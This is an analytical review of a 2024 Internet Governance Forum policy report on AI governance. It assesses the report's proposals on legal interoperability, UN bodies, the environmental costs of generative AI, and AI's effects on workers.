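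The most useful addition is the call for compatibility mechanisms, which let governments keep different laws while reducing duplicate work. Besides mutual recognition, these include reliance on international standards, certificates that several countries accept, and joint safety testing. The paper's boxed example of best practice is a joint statement by the EU, the UK and the US on competition in generative AI. The statement sets out shared principles but gives companies no way to reuse an assessment from one country in another, so the comparison between Singapore and the United States would have been a much better choice.

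The team also wants shared definitions of key legal terms. The 2023 report had raised the lack of them as a problem but made no recommendation about it. Without shared definitions, two governments could sign the same sentence about "high-risk AI" and mean different things by it. The team quotes one definition of "risk", from the standard ISO 31000, as the impact of uncertainty on objectives, and another, from the UN's disaster-risk office, as the probability of a negative outcome for people, systems or assets. With hiring software, a risk in the first sense might be that the seller misses its sales target, and a risk in the second sense might be that the software rejects qualified applicants.

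Shared risk categories would build on such definitions and could save companies a lot of legal work. They are harder to agree on, though, because a category usually brings duties. If Singapore adopted the EU's category for recruitment without the EU's duties, the common label would achieve little, but adopting the duties too would mean giving up its own approach. The best compromise is probably to agree on how to describe a system and its possible harms, and let each country decide how strictly to regulate it.

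The team also proposes secure environments where countries and companies could test AI systems under several sets of rules before selling them. In the hiring example, the company could learn about a bias problem in Singapore while the software was still cheap to change. The team doesn't say who would run or pay for these environments, or whether a regulator would have to accept the results. If the results had no legal recognition, small companies might see the testing as one more test to pass.

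The last major addition is an international commons of anonymised data for AI research in fields such as healthcare and transport. Researchers could use it to train medical AI on data from patients beyond a few rich countries. But detailed health records are hard to anonymise, because a rare disease, an age and a hospital may be enough to identify someone, and removing those details makes the data less useful. The team mentions safer methods, including secure research facilities and multi-party computation, which lets organisations calculate a joint result without sharing their data with each other. These seem more promising than a common pool. The team also admits that countries disagree about what counts as personal data and are reluctant to share sensitive information. A small project in one field would therefore be a better start than a global framework.

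### Common rules and local autonomy

The team wants both global alignment and respect for regional differences. It warns that seeking consensus could weaken human rights protections, and that a single set of global standards could stifle innovation. Yet it recommends a unified scheme of risk categories and, in its conclusion, "universal guidelines". It doesn't say what should happen when these aims conflict.

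The Riyadh panellists disagreed about this more than the official summary suggests. Jimena Viveros called a patchwork of initiatives "completely insufficient" and said that only a binding treaty would be enough. Benifei expected countries to keep different domestic models but wanted common definitions, with levels of risk as a shared language. When an audience member asked whether governments should define AI before trying to govern it, he advised keeping the definition minimal and focusing on concrete applications. Anita Gurumurthy argued that technical interoperability is compatible with a country's freedom to make its own policy. She also asked who benefits from openness, since without safeguards it can let the largest companies exploit other people's work. The Internet Governance Forum's summary of the session describes fragmented or local approaches as insufficient, which is closer to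 Viveros's position than to the others'.

A treaty would prevent companies from escaping its rules by moving to a more lenient member country, and small states would not have to copy rules that larger ones wrote. But it is hard to get governments to agree on anything specific. Mauricio Gibson, a British official at the Riyadh workshop, said that negotiators completed the Council of Europe's AI convention because they kept its language broad and flexible enough for different legal systems. That was a reasonable compromise for a first treaty, but the convention's broad language doesn't specify which tests a software company should run.

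At the same workshop, Sam Daws of Oxford University made the more practical suggestion that governments study each other's plans while their own laws are still in draft, because positions are hard to change after a region has negotiated them. Small changes in wording at that stage can prevent later conflicts while leaving a country almost all of its autonomy. The advice comes too late for the AI Act but is still useful to the many countries without an AI law.

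### What the UN has added since

The Global Digital Compact proposed a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, two new UN bodies relevant to the main gap. It also called for cooperation among standards organisations and for a working group on data governance. The team welcomed the Compact's aims but complained that it did not explain how groups outside government would take part. The team also recommended the IGF as the ideal home for a global dialogue. Both bodies now exist, but the General Assembly did not follow that advice.

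The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The report covers seven areas, from AI science and the economy to security and human rights, and Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes it as a shared evidence base for member states. That evidence could help governments that lack their own experts, and it might make shared risk categories easier to discuss. Each country would still have to decide how much harm to tolerate, since evidence alone cannot settle that. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* says the panel must be independent enough for its science to be credible, but close enough to political reality for governments to use its findings.

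The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) describes it as a space for comparing regional approaches and, where appropriate, making them interoperable without replacing them. This is close to what the network wanted. But the participants' statements differed widely. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on international human rights law, while the statements of Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. The most common theme was access to AI technology, which supports Zhang's point about priorities.

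The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also hold talks among governments on "common understandings" about the priority areas for international AI governance. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the results will feed into a review of the Compact in September 2027. These talks are almost exactly what the network proposed in its first recommendation.

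The UN has therefore supplied a meeting place, a source of evidence and a process for choosing priorities. Neither body is responsible for comparing national laws in detail or arranging mutual recognition, the kinds of coordination that would help the company with the hiring software. States could still ask for such work in 2027. It would probably be easier to start with technical matters such as test methods and reporting formats, because the governments in Geneva disagreed most about human rights, and the EU treats hiring as high-risk largely out of concern about discrimination.

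## Environmental costs of generative AI and effects on workers

The environment team in the 2024 report by Friedman Levy and colleagues thinks that policy on AI and the environment focuses too much on energy efficiency. Even an efficient data centre uses chips, which require mining and manufacturing and are eventually scrapped. The team therefore examines generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, across the six stages of a "value chain" model from the consultancy McKinsey.

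### Costs at each stage

| Stage | What it covers | Costs the team names | Figure for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | Chips and the data centres that house them | Mining, toxic chemicals, cooling water, electronic waste | Over 200 kg of CO2 to make one high-performance chip |
| Cloud platforms | Computing power for rent | Electricity, water, hardware upgrades | Training a model emits as much as five cars |
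| Foundation models | Large general-purpose models such as GPT-4 | Electricity for training and for answering users | None |
| Model hubs and operations | Stores of models and tools for running them | Storage and repeated updates | None |
| Applications | Chatbots, image generators and similar products | Electricity for real-time use | None |
| Services | Consulting and support | The computing behind the services | None |

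The value chain helps identify companies that could reduce the damage, but it is a poor way to add the damage up. When a customer asks a bank's chatbot a question, the same electricity could count under cloud platforms, foundation models and applications, and also under services if a consultancy runs the chatbot. In an appendix, the team admits that value chain analysis has a limited environmental focus and no standard method. It suggests combining the analysis with life cycle assessment, which follows one product from mining to disposal under international standards. This is a good idea because life cycle assessment can measure the damage.

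Some of the hardware evidence covers much more than AI. The world produced 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022 and officially collected and recycled only 22% of it, but that total includes everything from phones to fridges. The team links the rising demand for lithium, cobalt and nickel mainly to electric cars and renewable energy. Meena Lysko, a South African consultant on the Riyadh panel, also used electric cars as her main example when she described forest loss and forced displacement around Congolese cobalt mines. These harms are serious, but neither she nor the team estimates AI's share of them.

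### Checking the energy figures

The team attributes the "five cars" comparison to a 2019 study and applies it to models like GPT-3, which OpenAI did not release until 2020. The study, by Emma Strubell and colleagues, estimated the emissions of an automated search through many possible designs for a language model. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) explain that the search used small test tasks, while the 2019 study had assumed full-size ones. The estimate was 284 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, and the real figure was 3.2 tonnes. Newspapers then presented the estimate as the emissions from training a single model. Seven of the correction's nine authors worked at Google, which had run the search, so they had an interest in a low number but also had the measurements.

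Patterson and colleagues calculated that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. By the original comparison, that is nearly ten cars, so the team's figure is too low for GPT-3, though it was far too high for the search. The team cites the same paper elsewhere and could have used its number. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022) gives a lower estimate of about 400 tonnes, partly because it assumes faster chips than OpenAI had measured.

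The team also cites figures for the image generator Stable Diffusion from a 2024 study by Berthelot and colleagues, which gives 360 tonnes of CO2 equivalent and 8.93 million megajoules (about 2.48 million kilowatt-hours) a year. The emissions equal those of two round trips by a passenger jet between San Francisco and New York, at the 180 tonnes per trip given by Patterson and colleagues. The team attributes the total to the "model", but the study assessed a whole service, including data centres, networks and users' devices. The total is therefore not closely comparable with the GPT-3 figure, which covers one training run and excludes hardware manufacturing.

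One model is therefore a small environmental problem, and the concern is AI's total impact. In 2021, Patterson and colleagues wrote that the "long-feared explosion" in data centres' energy use had not happened. Computing capacity had grown by 550% since 2010, but energy use by only 6%. Efficiency has not kept up so well since then. The team notes that Google's emissions were 48% higher in 2023 than in 2019, though this figure covers the whole company and not just AI.

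Mutaz Ghuni, the Saudi deputy minister, told the Riyadh audience that data centres' power use would rise from seven gigawatts to 63 by 2030, and that weather forecasting accounted for 30% of the present total. He gave no source for either claim, according to the Internet Governance Forum's transcript. The forecasting claim is implausible because it would mean 2.1 gigawatts, the output of about two large nuclear reactors, while a weather service's supercomputer typically needs a few megawatts.

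### Metrics and missing data

The team proposes five metrics: carbon footprint, energy efficiency, electronic waste, use of natural resources such as water and minerals, and socio-economic impact. The first four are measurable, and the team suggests units such as kilograms of CO2 per hour of computing or per answer. The team gives no unit for socio-economic impact. It defines this metric mostly as a way to evaluate sustainability, which is also the purpose of the other four.

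Companies should publish totals as well as averages. If the energy per answer halves while the number of answers quadruples, a company can report a large gain in efficiency even though its total energy use has doubled.

The team complains that most developers don't release the data needed for good policy. Disclosure has improved a little. In July 2025 the French developer Mistral published a life cycle assessment of its model Mistral Large 2, which estimated that training and 18 months of use produced 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours. Google's figure leaves out training, and a median for text prompts doesn't help much in estimating the energy that AI agents use on tasks lasting hours. Since that month, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document the models'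 known or estimated energy use. They must give this to regulators on request but don't have to publish it.

### From the 2023 recommendations to those of 2024

The environment chapter in the Internet Governance Forum's *Strengthening multistakeholder approach to global AI governance* (2023) is mostly about how AI could help the environment. One of its two case studies describes software that predicts food shortages in southern Malawi from household surveys. The other, on "climate disaster management", describes two Indian government apps, though one gives alerts about earthquakes, which are not climate disasters. Shamira Ahmed led the drafting in both years. The 2024 report improves on the earlier one by paying more attention to the environmental harm AI itself causes.

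However, the 2024 paper omits the strongest recommendation of 2023, which would have made it mandatory to monitor and report the environmental impact of AI. The team asks governments and international organisations to create standard metrics, but none of its recommendations would oblige a company to report anything. This is strange given how much the team complains about missing data. The 2023 recommendation that data centres adopt renewable energy is now only a suggested indicator.

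The overview and the full paper each make seven recommendations, six of which appear in both. The shared ones cover metrics, local innovation, development aid, hardware reuse, data governance and "decolonial socio-technical foresight". The remaining one is better coordination within the UN in the overview, and global AI governance frameworks that take the environment into account in the full paper. Lysko supported the metrics but wanted them to be adaptable, because the important materials and energy sources may be different in ten years. She also suggested an eighth recommendation, on mining in outer space, though this seems much less urgent than mining on Earth.

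The team recommends that rich countries use aid to help poorer ones build sustainable AI infrastructure, train local experts, create green jobs and obtain free tools such as open-source AI. It criticises dependence on foreign consultants and tied aid, which the recipient must spend on the donor's own companies. It doesn't suggest an amount or explain why AI should come before clinics and schools funded from the same budgets. In Riyadh, Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change usefully added the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" from international environmental law, under which all countries share the duty to protect the environment but the more powerful ones have to do more. This would at least give the team a basis for deciding who pays.

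Reusing hardware reduces waste and mining, but it can increase emissions. Based on measurements for GPT-3, one of its chips would use about 3,200 kilowatt-hours in a year of constant work, including cooling. On the average American grid of 2020, this would emit nearly 1.4 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. By the team's figure, making a new chip emits about 0.2 tonnes. If the new chip did the same work with half the electricity, it would offset the emissions from its manufacture in under four months. With electricity as clean as Google reported for its Iowa data centre, this would take more than a year and a half. Old chips are therefore best reused where electricity is clean, but the team doesn't discuss this trade-off.

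The team calls for "decolonial socio-technical foresight". Foresight here means working out possible futures, including a technology's effects on society. The team wants poorer countries, and communities that colonialism and its aftermath have pushed aside, to do this for themselves instead of simply adopting the plans of rich countries and their companies. For example, before a foreign company builds a data centre in a dry region, the residents might compare the region's future with and without it. They could then ask for a cooling system that needs less water, a different site, or no data centre at all. The team doesn't say who would organise this or whether the government would have to respect the result. These questions are difficult because a government may want the investment even when the residents don't.

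### Case studies of other kinds of AI

The team introduces its four case studies as examples of generative AI for conservation, saving resources and fighting climate change. Only the Ghana study fits that description, with generative AI writing code that converts readings from different brands of air quality sensor into one format. The Stable Diffusion study is about environmental harm.

The other two describe older kinds of AI. Fire-Net, a Malaysian and Indonesian project, finds forest fires by classifying the pixels of satellite images. The team gives the resolution as three metres but names the source as Landsat-8, whose standard images have a resolution of 30 metres. An African research network uses AI to map livestock in Uganda, recognise crop diseases in Kenya and assess the risk to mangroves in Benin.

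These projects seem worthwhile, but they don't show that generative AI makes up for its environmental costs. The team's comparison table describes generative AI as "limited in direct environmental applications" and traditional AI as more practical for saving energy and monitoring ecosystems. It would have been sensible to recommend the smaller, cheaper traditional systems where they work, but the team doesn't.

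### What AI does to work

The labour paper is the shortest of the four. It lists five opportunities and nine challenges, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

On productivity, the team cites a 2023 experiment in which generative AI improved the performance of highly skilled workers (758 management consultants) by almost 40%. The team omits the other main result. On a task chosen to be beyond the AI's abilities, the consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer, though AI can do much more now. The team also cites an OECD survey in which most workers who used AI reported doing better work and enjoying it more. These respondents could not include people who had already lost their jobs to AI.

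The benefits for disabled workers are more convincing because each tool removes a specific barrier, though the team gives no figures. Software that turns speech into text helps deaf people participate at work, and generative AI can rewrite documents in Easy Read, a simple format with pictures.

The report acknowledges that it is too early to count the jobs lost to AI. It usefully points out that many of the jobs at risk in developing countries are formal ones with a regular wage, and that people who lose them may end up in informal work with less protection.

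The team expects many more jobs to change than disappear. One change is algorithmic management, in which employers collect data from workers' computers, phones, vehicles or badges, and software uses it to assign tasks and judge performance. At worst, this pushes people to work at an unsafe pace or skip breaks. According to the Internet Governance Forum's summary, participants in the October workshop had asked for more emphasis on job quality and on the effects of dealing with machines instead of human managers. The report now lists job quality first among the challenges.

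The team also describes data labelling, in which people prepare and check the material that AI systems learn from. Much of this work is done in the Global South, sometimes with long hours and precarious contracts. The team cites a 2023 *Time* magazine investigation that found Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic.

### Joint committees and the other recommendations

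The overview contains seven key recommendations:

- a role for workers and unions in national and international decisions on AI
- codes of conduct for the use of AI in organisations
- worker involvement in designing and testing the systems they will use
- joint committees of workers and managers, along with discussion forums for each sector
- international standards that protect workers from abuses of algorithmic management and protect their personal data
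- guidelines for using AI to safeguard workers' rights
- common methods for monitoring AI's effect on the labour market

The full paper has twelve measures. Those missing from the overview include retraining workers, redeploying them where possible, and sharing the gains from higher productivity with them. The selection is odd, because someone about to lose their job would care more about these than about a code of conduct.

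The joint committees would have equal numbers of workers and managers and would oversee the introduction of AI. If a warehouse company wanted to buy software that sets a target for each worker, the workers on the committee could point out that the target leaves no time to go to the toilet, and the company could fix this before signing the contract. But the team doesn't say how a committee would resolve a tie.

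It cites German works councils as an example of worker influence over technology, but unlike the joint committee, a works council has only employees as members. The council can block monitoring software until it and the employer agree, and if they can't, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. Without a similar rule, a tie on the joint committee would probably leave the decision with management, so having equal numbers from each side would not achieve much.

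Employers might object that committees would delay every software update, expose suppliers' trade secrets and be impractical in a company with eight employees. Unions have reason to worry that a company could use a friendly committee to avoid collective bargaining, especially if managers choose the workers' representatives. Most of these objections could be met by letting workers or their unions choose their own representatives, limiting the committee to systems that affect pay, workload, hiring or dismissal, and giving it a deadline and a neutral chair. The workers would also need paid time and independent advice. The team tells unions to build up their own AI expertise, but doesn't say who should pay for it.

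A committee in a technology company's head office would not help a data labeller who works for a subcontractor in Nairobi. None of the twelve recommendations deals specifically with data labellers, although the team describes their conditions as a problem. In Riyadh, Gurumurthy asked for this to be added, so that transnational companies would bear some responsibility for working conditions when they outsource AI work to subcontractors. The chain of responsibility that the liability team wants to study might suit this problem better than it suits a missed diagnosis, because the Australian law behind it is about safety in a supply chain.

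Brando Benifei, the member of the European Parliament, compared AI to electricity and steam power and called for lifelong learning, tax and budget policies, and a new welfare system to distribute the gains. In its summary of the session, the Internet Governance Forum adds the internet to his comparisons, but he had explicitly rejected that one because he considered AI more pervasive. The labour paper needed more on policies beyond the workplace, because a joint committee that can improve the software in a warehouse can't do much for people the warehouse no longer employs.

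### Evidence and rules since the report

The call for common methods of monitoring looks better now than in 2024, because researchers have reached conflicting results. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University reported that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Earlier that year, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours in eleven exposed occupations in Denmark. Both findings could be right, since young people looking for their first job may suffer before those who already have one. Common methods would make it easier to tell whether the results differ because of the countries, the age groups or the measurements.

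The team also noted that no international labour standard covered emerging technologies. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate such standards, was already preparing one on work through digital platforms. In June 2025 its members decided that this should be a binding convention with a more detailed recommendation, and left the final negotiations for June 2026. The draft included rules on the automated systems platforms use to manage people, which is close to what the team wanted. But a convention binds only the countries that ratify it. This one would also cover only platform work, so it could help data labellers who find tasks through an online platform, but not those with ordinary jobs at outsourcing companies.
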